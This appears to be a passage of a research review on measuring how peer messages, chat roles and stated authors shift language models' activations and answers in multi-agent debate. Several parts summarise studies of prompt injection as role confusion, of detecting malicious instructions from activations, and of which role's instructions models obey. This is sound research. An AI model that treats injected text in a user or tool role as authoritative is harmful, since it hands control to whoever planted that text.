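Margolin's study comes closest to a frozen-peer replay with recorded activations. The model writes fresh replies to fixed messages, and the recordings cover all 48 layers at the last token before each of 1,740 replies. At layer 12, the activations of models that received loss-framed messages remained measurably different from those of models that received neutral ones, even on the last trading day. But the peer, UBS, cannot respond in any condition, so the study cannot show what a live peer would add. The activations also come from a 16-bit rerun of conversations that the model originally generated with 4-bit weights, so they are not exactly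 the activations that produced the replies.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the replay needs a no-peer baseline. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The study kept the 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in separate calls that started from its first answer. It saw no peer information in one call, the other agents' answers in another, and their answers with reasoning in a third.

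| What the agent saw | Share of the 5,200 pairs that changed answer |
|---|---|
| No peer information | 36.98% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

About 37% of the answers changed without any peer, so a study without this no-peer condition would have greatly overestimated the peers' influence. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the answer stayed the same without peer information, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer when the peers' answers were shown.

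The baseline depends on how the researcher asks for a second answer. In a separate test on the benchmark GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider" it. The baseline also depends on the model. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its MMLU-Pro answers without peers and only 48% after seeing peers' answers. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give a negative peer effect, even though some answers moved to a peer's choice. Hao and colleagues handle this by looking at the pairs that were stable without peers, but they tested stability with a single call. Three identical calls on GPQA-Diamond gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, so some of the 29.3% might have changed without peers on another attempt.

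The experiment measures answers and exposure to peers, but not activations. It also does not test responsiveness, because the peers' messages were their first answers, written before any agent had seen another's work.

Zheng and colleagues used live peers, in 30-round conversations between copies of the same model. The agents completed a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the topic, before and after, and the researchers summed the changes across five traits. In one scenario, the average change was 0.76 for agents that had no conversation and 1.68 for those that talked to one another. Agents that worked alone with the same number of model calls changed by 1.45, so about three-quarters of the increase occurred without a partner. The proportions were almost the same in the second scenario.

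The remaining difference between talking and working alone was 0.23 in one scenario and 0.20 in the other. With eight live runs and five solo runs in each scenario, neither difference was statistically significant. A frozen peer still supplies arguments that an agent working alone never sees, so the difference between live and frozen peers may well be even smaller. If activations behave like these questionnaire answers, a study of responsiveness will need many more runs.

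## What changes when the same text moves to another role?

A role swap always changes the activations, because the text now has different tokens around it. The size of the change depends on the model and the two roles. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* compared three roles in 25 open-weight models. Moving a text between the user and system roles had only a somewhat larger effect than changing one ordinary word. But in 13 of the models, putting the same text in the assistant role set its activations apart from those in the other two roles.

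In the pipes example, the focal model receives the peer's words in a user message, and the uncertainty score is 0.9. To test whether the role contributes to that score, the researcher copies the saved sixth-round prompt and moves the peer's last message to the system, assistant or tool role. She runs the focal model once on each version and reads the score at the same final question. The model writes no new replies, so the versions can't diverge as they do in a frozen-peer replay.

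### What moves along with the role

The tokens that name the role have to change, but the template may change other text too. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message, and the gpt-oss templates add a tag that marks the text as a final answer. User messages get neither the block nor the tag. The templates of Moonlight-16B-A3B and Apertus-8B open with a default system message if the developer supplies none, so moving the peer's message to the system role also deletes the default.

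Some templates prevent the swap. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that Gemma-3-27B's template has no separate system role and adds system text to the user's turn. A researcher who moved a message from user to system in that model might give it almost the same tokens both times and conclude that roles don't matter. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the researchers could not place a system message late in Qwen 3.5's prompts, because the template rejects any system message that is not first.

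A system message usually sits at the start of the prompt, while a peer's sixth message comes near the end. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models can learn to use closeness to the start as a shortcut for identifying system text. As system tokens moved farther from the start, the models gradually stopped treating them as instructions.

Message boundaries also affect which instruction a model follows. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models pairs of mutually exclusive instructions. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and whether its reasoning was switched on. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%. A template that merges two neighboring messages can therefore change the outcome even if the role has no effect.

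Finally, developers train many models to give the roles different authority. In the usual ordering, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results. If the peer's message tells the focal model to drop its answer, moving it to the system role may turn a suggestion into an order. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured this authority in eight models with pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose:

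authority = share following the system instruction − share following the first instruction when both are in the user message

The result was positive for three models (up to +0.45, for Gemma-4-31B), close to zero for two, and negative for three (down to −0.29, for Llama-3.1-8B). The negative values may not be due to the role. Only the first term has the two instructions in separate messages, and separating them hurt the first instruction in Laddha and colleagues' tests too.

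Laddha and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the first instruction its own message in both conditions. In tasks about calling tools and writing files, models followed the same labeled text over a conflicting instruction less often when it was a system message than when it was a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Researchers therefore can't assume that the system role adds authority and have to test the model they are using.

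### One text in three roles

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* reduced the influence of authority by using 150 neutral descriptions that contain nothing to obey, such as one of a ledger page with three entries. The texts were 49 to 65 tokens long, and none included an instruction, a role name, or a word such as "I" or "you". The researchers placed each text in an assistant, a user and a system message in turn, always followed by the same user message. In the main experiment the text opened the conversation, and in a second one it answered a user's request. The researchers fitted directions on 75 texts and measured activations on the other 75, which shared no wording with the first set.

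The first of three measures compares distances between activations. Let D_AU be the distance between the activations for a text in the assistant and user roles, and define D_AS and D_US in the same way for the other pairs of roles. The ratio for the assistant role is

R_A = D_US / ½(D_AU + D_AS)

If the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 8 from each, then R_A is 2 / ½(8 + 8) = 0.25. The corresponding ratio for each of the other two roles is 8 / ½(8 + 2) = 1.6, so the assistant version differs most from the others. A layer passed the test if R_A was the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the texts, using activations either averaged over the text or taken at the last token of the prompt. A model passed if any layer beyond the first third passed.

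Thirteen of the 25 models passed. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version of the text was distinct at all 64 layers. The paper calls this difference a self-index, meaning a mark on material that belongs to the model's own role. It does not address whether the model experiences anything.

The second measure uses the model's predictions of the next token at each position in the text. It compares two probability distributions P and Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

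KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where x runs over the possible next tokens. The researchers computed the divergence of the assistant version from each of the other two, took the smaller value, and divided it by the divergence between the user and system versions. A result above 1 means that predictions in the assistant role differ more from the other roles than those two differ from each other.

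The third measure is how much of the difference between two versions remains by the end of the text. The researchers computed it as √(C_last / C_first), where C is the part of the squared activation difference shared by differently worded texts, and C_first and C_last are its values over the first and last thirds of the text. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant role and the other roles kept 99% of its size, while the difference between the user and system roles kept 50%.

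Interpreting these numbers requires knowing what any small edit would do, so the researchers also left the text in a user message and changed one word in a sentence before it, such as "hospital's record" to "school's record". The 32 word pairs covered places, times, names, weather and other topics. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference made by changing such a word kept 39% of its size.

The table gives medians for each group of models. "Recognized" refers to a test in which the model had to state who wrote the text.

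| Group | Number of models | Divergence of assistant from other roles, relative to user–system divergence | User–system divergence, relative to changing a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant text did not stand apart | 12 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Stood apart but not recognized | 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Stood apart and recognized | 7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

The last column overstates how much the role changes the activations themselves. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the change in activations, so factors of 1.2 to 2.9 correspond to activation changes about 1.1 to 1.7 times as large as those a word makes. This conversion is rough because, across the 25 models, the divergence rose somewhat less steeply than the square.

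Most peer messages arrive in the user role, so the researcher will usually be choosing whether to move them to system or to assistant. Moving a neutral message from user to system should have an effect not much larger than replacing "hospital" with "school", so she needs a word control to detect anything beyond that. Moving it to assistant is a much stronger change in some models and a weak one in others. Changing a word moved the predictions 8% as much as the assistant–user swap did in the seven models that distinguished assistant text from text in other roles, and 81% as much in the 12 that did not.

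### Recognition and the edits

The researchers asked each model "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered three choices: you, the user or the system. They counted a model as recognizing its assistant messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for them than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for the rest. The weakest of the seven, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, answered "you" for only 17% of assistant messages, against at most 5% of the others. A high rate for assistant messages would not be enough on its own, because a model may answer "you" just as often for other messages. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6V-Flash answered "you" with a probability of 55% for assistant messages and 54% for others.

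All seven models that passed this test were among the 13 whose assistant text stood apart. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be C(13,7) / C(25,7), or about 0.004. The calculation treats the models as independent, but several come from the same families, so it overstates the evidence.

The researchers then edited the activations to test whether the difference causes the recognition. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most. They changed an activation x in one version by copying its components along those directions from y, the activation at the same position in the other version:

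x′ = x + (y − x)BBᵀ

Here the columns of the matrix B are the eight directions. Everything in x outside those directions stays the same. "Removal" gives an assistant message the components of the user version, and "installation" does the reverse. Neither edit changed the tokens that name the role.

Removal reduced the rate of "you" to at most 7% in all seven configurations tested (six models, one of them with and without reasoning). Installation made models claim user messages, but less reliably. It closed between 9% and 126% of the gap between the claim rates for unedited user messages and unedited assistant messages. At 126%, a model claimed edited user messages more often than its unedited assistant messages.

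Any edit might disrupt a model, so the researchers also copied components along eight random directions per layer. This changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points, while removing the fitted directions changed it by at least 17. These bounds are close because some models rarely answered "you" even without edits. In Qwen3.8-27B and the gpt-oss models, the first set of random directions shifted the gap by no more than 6%, so the evidence is strongest for those models. In MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, removing random directions closed 36% of the gap. After the edits, every configuration still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about a number in the message or an unrelated multiplication.

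The same directions affected behavior even when no question mentioned authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message announced having chosen a secret number. The focal model should wait for a guess if that message was in the assistant role and make a guess if it was in the user role. Under one version of the rules, removal reduced the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the number's owner by 53 percentage points, and installation raised it by 56. Random directions changed the share by at most 2 points. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal had no effect on play, although it had eliminated that model's claims of authorship. The model may have used information outside the eight directions to determine its part in the game.

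### How much of the difference comes from the template?

Assistant text stood apart in 13 models. Eleven of these, including all seven that recognized the text, use templates that add formatting to assistant messages. Most of the other 12 models use templates that add nothing. This suggests that the added tokens, rather than the role itself, might account for much of the difference.

For Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers tested this by leaving out the empty reasoning block. With reasoning off, the assistant text was distinct at 9 of 64 layers instead of all 64, and the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. The effect was smaller with reasoning on, where the text was still distinct at 51 layers and the model identified 63% of its assistant messages as its own.

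Hiding the two added tokens from all later positions reduced the rate only from 77% to 61% in the smaller gpt-oss model and from 97% to 94% in the larger one. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B passed the distance test with no added formatting. Formatting therefore cannot explain every case, but it explains most of the effect in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning.

One of the paper's arguments against the template explanation is that installation works on user messages, which have none of this formatting. But the installed components come from a version that did have it, so installation shows what they do once present, not whether the role or the formatting produced them. The empty block is one way this template marks the model's own messages, so whether it counts as part of the role is partly a matter of definition. Anyone reporting an assistant-role effect should say whether it persists without the block.

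The order of turns can also change the classification. Gemma-4-31B's assistant text was not distinct when it opened the conversation, but when it answered a user's request, it was distinct at the last token of the prompt in 40 of 60 layers, and the model recognized it. A peer's message in the middle of a long exchange is more like an answer to a request than an opening turn, so the researcher should place the text after a user's request if the template allows it.

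### The tool role

A peer's output often arrives as a tool result, for instance when the focal model calls another model to check its work. Programs differ in which role they give this result, and *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* allows for either the user role or the tool role. The researcher has to read the saved prompt to see which role her program used.

Laddha and colleagues tested the tool role, which the self-index study did not, but they recorded only the models' answers. When an instruction in a user message conflicted with one in a tool result, Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the user's instruction 53% of the time, and Qwen3.5-2B with reasoning followed it 79% of the time. These figures do not show how far a message's activations move when it goes from the user role to the tool role, or whether they move further than when a word is changed.

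A tool result also needs a tool call. In Laddha and colleagues' prompts, the assistant has already called a function that reads a configuration file, and the tool message returns the result. Moving the peer's message about the pipes into the tool role would add a call that the focal model appears to have made. The researcher could keep that call in both versions. In the user version, the tool would return a neutral line, and the peer's message would follow in a user message. The tool version should also include the neutral line, outside the tool result, so that both versions contain the same text.

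### Probes for roles

Role probes do cover the tool role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, developed them to measure which role a model's activations indicate for each token. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to identify roles from content, because user messages tend to be questions and assistant messages tend to be answers. The researchers therefore took passages of web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn (system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning). Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn to distinguish the roles only from the markers.

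Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, built probes in the same way for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 630 documents for training and 70 for validation. Their probe is a multinomial logistic regression, which computes the probability of role r from an activation h as

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where w_r and b_r are weights and an offset learned for each role, and the sum covers all the roles. The probe reads only the tokens of the passage, not the markers around it, so the marker's influence has to have reached the passage through the model's own computation.

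Ye and colleagues tested whether probes trained on web text would work on conversations. In an exchange about gardening with the correct markers, their probe's estimate of the probability that text was reasoning averaged 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. They also found that text written in the style of one role can register as that role even when its markers name another.

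Given this finding, a peer's answer in a user message may register partly as assistant text on a role probe, because models write in similar ways. The same words have the same style in both roles, so the researcher should compare the probe's output across the swap rather than treat a single value as the role that the focal model assigned. The researcher should also account for position, because Ye and colleagues found that text registered less as system text the later it appeared, and that inserting new system markers did not reverse the decline.

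Gupta and Tembey's study also shows how to match templates. The researchers compared five methods of detecting malicious instructions from a model's internal computations, using 1,000 harmless texts as controls. Every text, harmful or harmless, had the same system message, field names and order of roles. The researchers recorded where each field started and ended, and checked that these positions matched the intended tokens after the template was applied. They also recomputed the activations for the harmless texts in the new format instead of reusing values from an earlier run, because changing the format alone changes activations.

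Even with matched templates, a probe can score well by detecting the condition instead of the property of interest. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict whether the model would follow the system or the user, and it was 97% accurate. A classifier given only the type of instruction, the wording styles and which instruction was in which role was 80% accurate. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points, while comparing the probe with chance (50%) would have suggested that they added 47.

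### When the difference survives or vanishes

Suppose the uncertainty score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when the peer's message is in the user role, and by the same amount when it is in the assistant role. The rise then does not depend on which of these two roles holds the message. The message's content may be enough to cause the rise, but longer prompts or extra turns could also be the cause unless the no-peer baseline rules them out.

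This conclusion requires evidence that the focal model distinguished the two roles. In a model like Qwen3.6-27B, where assistant text was not distinct from text in other roles, a rise that persists after the role change might mean only that the manipulation was too weak. Researchers can check this with the distances between versions or the question about who wrote the message.

The activations can also change without affecting the score. In the self-index study's notation, moving a text to the assistant role adds an offset u to its activations, plus smaller differences ε that depend on the text. The score along the direction v then changes by

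s_A − s_U = v · u + v · (ε_A − ε_U)

If v is at right angles to u, the first term is zero however large u is. Two versions can therefore get the same uncertainty score even if the model processed them differently. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the choice of direction matters even for one property. They used three standard methods to fit a direction to the same data, and all three directions separated the two outcomes. But the average cosine similarity between pairs of directions, ignoring sign, was only 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 would mean parallel. The researcher should report the overall distance between versions along with the score.

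If the rise disappears when the message changes roles, the rise depended on the original role or something else that changed with it. The following checks narrow down the cause.

| What else may have moved | Check |
|---|---|
| Formatting that the template adds | Remove it or hide it from later tokens, then repeat the swap |
| A default system message | Write it out in every version |
| Position in the prompt | Add neutral text so that the message starts at the same token position in each version |
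| Turn order | Repeat the swap with the message in a different place in the conversation |
| Merged or missing messages | Compare the token IDs of the versions |
| Authority | Use a message without instructions, and test whose instructions the model follows |

A neutral message of the same length should go through the same swap, because the role alone might shift the uncertainty score. If the peer's message scores 0.9 in the user role and 0.6 in the assistant role, while the neutral message scores 0.4 and 0.1, both have fallen by 0.3. The peer's message still scores 0.5 higher than the neutral one in each role, so the swap has lowered both scores without changing the effect of the peer's message.

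The user role does not identify who sent the text, so even a clear effect of that role would not show that the focal model responds to the text as something another AI wrote. Testing that requires changing the stated author while keeping the role the same.

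## What changes when the same text is credited to another author?

The author named in a prompt can change how strongly a text influences the focal model, even if the text and its role stay the same. In debates among copies of one model, presenting a peer's answer as the receiving model's own raised the odds of that answer two- to fourfold. Naming an AI instead of a human as the author had a much smaller effect in a study of 192,000 ratings, changing the averages by less than one percentage point. That study collected ratings and short explanations but no activations, so it does not show what the label changed inside the models.

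### Writing the labels

To run an author-label swap for the pipes, the researcher could send the focal model this user message, with one of four phrases in the brackets:

> One pipe fills a tank in 6 hours, and another fills it in 3 hours. How long do they need together? This answer comes from [author]: "4.5 hours. The two times average out." Consider it and give your own answer.

| Stated author | Phrase |
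|---|---|
| A human | a human, and not another AI |
| Another AI | another AI, and not a human |
| A copy of the focal model | a copy of you, not you |
| The focal model itself | you, not a copy of you |

Every phrase has six words and one comma. The human and AI phrases contain the same words in a different order, so a probe that reacts only to the word "AI" should score them about equally. The same goes for the two phrases with "you". The researcher still has to count the tokens, because tokenizers split words differently. She also has to drop the peer's remark about "your figure of 2 hours", which would make no sense coming from the focal model.

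The label comes before the message so that it can affect the activations at the message's own tokens. If it came afterwards, those activations would be the same in all four versions, and only later positions could differ. Trying both placements would show whether the label has to be present while the model processes the message.

As with a role swap, the researcher needs a word control. She could mention a day in the sentence and compare the effect of changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" with the effect of changing the credited author.

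### Relabeling a peer's answer as the model's own

Batra and colleagues ran debates among three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn. Their 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgment and safety. Each agent first answered alone, then answered again in three more rounds, each time after reading its own previous response and those of the other two agents. In the reflection control, it read only its own previous response.

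To check whether an agent's change of answer was settled before it wrote any reasoning, the researchers forced it to answer at that point. In Qwen, the forced answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of changes in debate and 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. A researcher can therefore look for the effect of peer messages in the activations just before the agent starts writing its reasoning.

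In debate, all three agents also agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in reflection. After twelve rounds on questions where they had disagreed at first, the agents were right or wrong together so often that their three votes were worth little more than one independent vote.

To measure influence on a finer scale, the researchers computed the answer margin

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

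where X is the receiving agent's previous answer and Y is the answer of a peer that disagreed. Suppose the focal model gives "2 hours" a probability of 60% and "4.5 hours" a probability of 20%. The margin is then log(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.1, and raising it by 1.1 logits would make the two answers equally likely.

In most models, this margin is itself an activation score. The model normalizes the last layer's activation to get a vector h and gives each possible next token the logit u · h, where u is a vector belonging to that token. A token's log probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The constant cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another, so

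m = (u_Y − u_X) · h

The margin therefore measures one direction at one layer and one position. An uncertainty direction in a middle layer could respond differently to the same label.

To isolate the label's effect, the researchers put the agent's previous response under the peer's label and the peer's response under the agent's. The margin moved toward the text now labeled as the agent's own by 0.749 logits in Qwen, 1.086 in Llama and 1.302 in Gemma. These shifts multiply the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. For comparison, adding the peers' bare answers to a prompt without peers shifted Qwen's margin by 0.59 logits. Adding only their reasoning shifted it by 1.31, and adding the full messages shifted it by 1.95.

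The position of the "own" slot in the prompt hardly mattered. Moving it to the other side of the peers' responses without changing the labels shifted the margin by −0.019, +0.024 and −0.032 logits in the three models, roughly a fortieth of the label's effect.

All agents were copies of one model, so differences in writing style between models cannot explain the result. But the swap changes two labels at once, marking the peer's text as the agent's "own" and the agent's text as a peer's. The "own" label also indicates which position the agent has already taken. A tendency to repeat that position could produce the shift even if the agent gave its own texts no extra credibility.

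### Track record and credentials

In another experiment, Batra and colleagues described the peer in a short parenthesis as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. All six descriptions had the same number of tokens in each model, and a seventh version had no description. The table shows how far, in logits, the margin moved toward the peer's answer.

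| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record instead of poor | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |

The author's track record mattered more than the credential in every model, though the size of the credential's effect varied about seventyfold. When the record was poor, making the author a professor raised the margin by only 0.010 logits in Qwen and lowered it by 0.383 in Llama and 0.097 in Gemma.

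In this experiment, the researchers also fitted a direction in Qwen's activations that separated "professor" prompts from "ordinary" ones. A randomly chosen "professor" prompt scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen "ordinary" prompt 85% of the time. Yet the credential moved Qwen's margin by only 0.077 logits, so a label can be easy to detect in the activations while hardly affecting the answer.

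The track record might have had the larger effect simply because it changed the activations more. To test this, the researchers took the difference between the last-layer activations of two prompts that varied only in the credential. They lengthened this difference to match the corresponding one for the track record, then added it to the activation of the prompt that described an ordinary member of the public. At equal length, the track record's effect was still 3.7 times the credential's in Qwen, 14.3 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma. The Llama figure is very uncertain (interval 7.3 to 69.6) because the credential's effect in that model was close to zero.

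They also replaced the activations at the description's tokens, one layer at a time. At layer 12 of 32, inserting activations from the strong-record prompt reproduced 24% of the record's effect in Qwen and only 3% in Llama. By that depth, most of the information had already spread to later tokens. Measuring only at the label's tokens in a middle layer could therefore miss most of the label's effect.

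### Blocking attention to the peer

To trace how a peer's message reaches the answer, Batra and colleagues blocked attention to the messages of disagreeing peers. They calculated the share of the peers' influence that this removed as

removed = [m(normal) − m(blocked)] / [m(normal) − m(filler)]

where "filler" means neutral text of the same length in place of the messages. At 100%, blocking attention to the messages has the same effect as deleting them.

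Blocking all attention to the messages removed 132% of the influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma, which the researchers interpret as all of it. It removed only 80% in Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model in which 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 carry earlier text forward in a recurrent state that an attention mask cannot block. The remaining fifth of the influence probably traveled through those layers, although testing only one hybrid model cannot rule out other explanations.

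Losing part of the context does not explain the result. Blocking the final token's attention to an equally long part of the agent's own earlier response increased the peers' influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. Blocking only the final token's attention to the peers' messages removed about 20% to 30% of their influence. Most of the influence therefore went first to tokens between the messages and the answer.

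The masking results show that a researcher who studies a hybrid model only through attention can underestimate a peer's influence. Because the masks covered whole messages, the results don't establish whether the author label's influence takes the same route.

### Labels in behavioral studies

Three studies changed labels and recorded only the models' behavior. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) removed the words that marked responses as an agent's own or a peer's. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) varied the stated author of short political and health-related statements. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied whom a model was told it was playing with in a game.

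| Study | What stayed fixed | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymized debate | The model, the task and the exchange of responses | Markers for "self" and "peer", present or absent | Without markers, one model's strong preference for the peer's answer almost vanished |
| Source framing | The statement and the rating task | The stated author | Small differences between "a person" and "an LLM", larger ones for nationality |
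| Public goods game | The rules, the payoffs and each player's goal | "Another AI agent" or the model's own name | Average contributions changed by up to about 4 points out of 10 |

Choi and colleagues considered cases in which an agent and its peer had disagreed. They measured how often the agent then adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). In their model of debate, the difference between the two is

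Δ = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / A

α is the weight the agent already gives to each answer, w is the extra weight that comes with the label, and A is the total weight over all answers. If both agents are copies of one model, either answer could have come from either agent, so the first bracket averages to zero. Removing the labels should make the second bracket zero too. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing them reduced the difference from 0.608 to 0.024 on the exam benchmark MMLU.

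In most of Choi and colleagues' tests, an answer carried more weight when labeled "peer" than when labeled "self", whereas the exchange experiment by Batra and colleagues found the opposite. Choi and colleagues used mostly different models, gave each agent one peer instead of two, and counted answers from full responses, while the exchange experiment measured the margin before the agent had written any reasoning. These differences could explain the conflicting results. Until someone runs both tests on the same model and prompts, researchers should not assume that an "own" label generally raises or lowers a text's influence.

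The source-framing study comes closest to changing only the credited author, because the text stayed identical across versions and each rating came from a separate request. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, and each model rated its agreement with all of them in ten versions of the request. One version named no author, and the other nine inserted "written by" and a source, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named language model.

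Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model, rather than mentioning no author, lowered average agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. It raised agreement by 0.60 points for o3-mini. But attributing the statement to "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for the first three models and raised it by 0.67 points for o3-mini. Some of the change may come from mentioning any author at all, so the researcher in the pipes example should compare two labels with each other.

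A label can also lead a model to score a statement on whether it suits its stated author, not only on whether the model agrees with it. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favor of Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 0.85 when the stated author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China". Its explanation for the zero was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle.

In the public goods game, two models each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pool. A player that contributed C points when the total was T earned

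(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

Each contributed point returned only 0.8 to the player who gave it, but both players earned more if both contributed everything. In the first study, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. When both players were told to maximize their own payoff, the four models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more on average if the prompt identified the opponent by the model's own name. When both were told to prioritize collective welfare, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less.

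These effects depended heavily on the prompts. In a second study, the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and asking for reasoning. When both players were self-interested, the change shrank to +0.1 points for GPT-4o and +0.5 for Sonnet 4, and became negative for the other two models.

The prompts also differed in more than the name. In the second study, the wording was playing "against another AI" in one version and playing "with" the named model in the other. Neither study included a condition with a third model's name, so part of the effect may come from giving the opponent any name. The prompt would also indicate to GPT-4o that it was playing itself only if GPT-4o recognized "GPT-4o" as its own name.

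The players' histories diverged after the first round, so later contributions reflect earlier moves as well as the label. The first round of the first study avoids this problem, and three of the four models showed gaps of 2 to 3 points there.

If the answer changes, the activation at the last token must have changed too, because the model computes the answer from it. But a label swap alters the tokens, so it would change activations even if the answer stayed the same. The behavioral results don't show in which layer, at which token or along which direction the relevant change occurs. In the pipes example, the focal model might switch to 4.5 hours because the label made it less certain of 2 hours, or because it follows that kind of author however certain it is. The answer would be the same in both cases, but the uncertainty score would have to rise only in the first. Outside researchers cannot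 check this for GPT-4o and o3-mini because OpenAI has not released the weights.

### When the text contradicts the label

A swap uses at least one false label for each text. Language models wrote every statement in Germani and Spitale's study, for example, so the label "a person" was always false. If the text contains evidence against its label, the focal model may give the label less weight, or its activations may reflect the conflict.

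Texts often contain evidence of whether a human or an AI wrote them. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes to the activations of six open-weight models and their post-trained versions as they processed German texts by humans and AIs. He measured how well the probes separated the two kinds of text using sensitivity d′, where 0 is chance and a negative value means that the two are in the wrong order. The median d′ was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the evidence lies largely in ordinary vocabulary and style.

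The models' answers made little use of this information. When asked whether a human or an AI had written each newspaper segment, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01, meaning it leaned more strongly toward "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A focal model's activations may therefore carry evidence against a false label even if the model never questions the label in words.

Laubrock found no single "AI-written" direction that could measure that evidence in all types of text. In the Gemma 3 models, a probe trained on newspaper segments put the chats in the wrong order, with a median d′ of −0.46 at the last prompt position. Probes trained on chats put the news texts in the right order but separated them only weakly. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on correctly labeled news judgments improved its answers about newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them for chats. A researcher testing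 whether the focal model's activations mark a debate message as AI-written therefore has to fit the probe on debate messages.

How a label is presented can also raise suspicion. In the first public goods study, Long and Teplica repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4 mentioned a "reminder" 125 times across 41 rounds, and in one game it counted the reminders up to the seventh. It also commented that "the human" had named its opponent. Such remarks were rare in 18,000 rounds and appeared only when the prompt gave the model's own name, but they suggest that researchers should state the label once, without emphasis.

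### Crossing actual and stated author

If every text carries its true label, the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of the text. Presenting texts by each actual author under each label separates them. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) did this with human readers in the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice written by people and 50 generated by GPT-4. They told participants that the advice came from humans or from an AI, or told them nothing about its source. The table shows average ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the two labeled groups.

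| Actual author | Label "human" | Label "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice was rated 0.27 points higher (3.91 versus 3.64) when each author's advice carried its true label, and 0.49 or 0.39 points higher when both carried the same label. Using only true labels would have understated GPT-4's advantage, because the AI label slightly lowered ratings. The actual author had a statistically significant effect, but the label's effect did not reach the study's significance threshold.

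For activations, let s(a, b) be the uncertainty score for a text by author a with label b, where H stands for human and M for model. The label's effect is

L = ½ [s(H, M) + s(M, M)] − ½ [s(H, H) + s(M, H)]

The same four scores also show whether false labels have an effect of their own:

F = ½ [s(H, M) + s(M, H)] − ½ [s(H, H) + s(M, M)]

In the quality ratings, L is −0.17 and F is only 0.05. If F were clearly different from zero in the focal model, the effect of a label would depend on whether the label fitted the text, and disbelief could be one reason.

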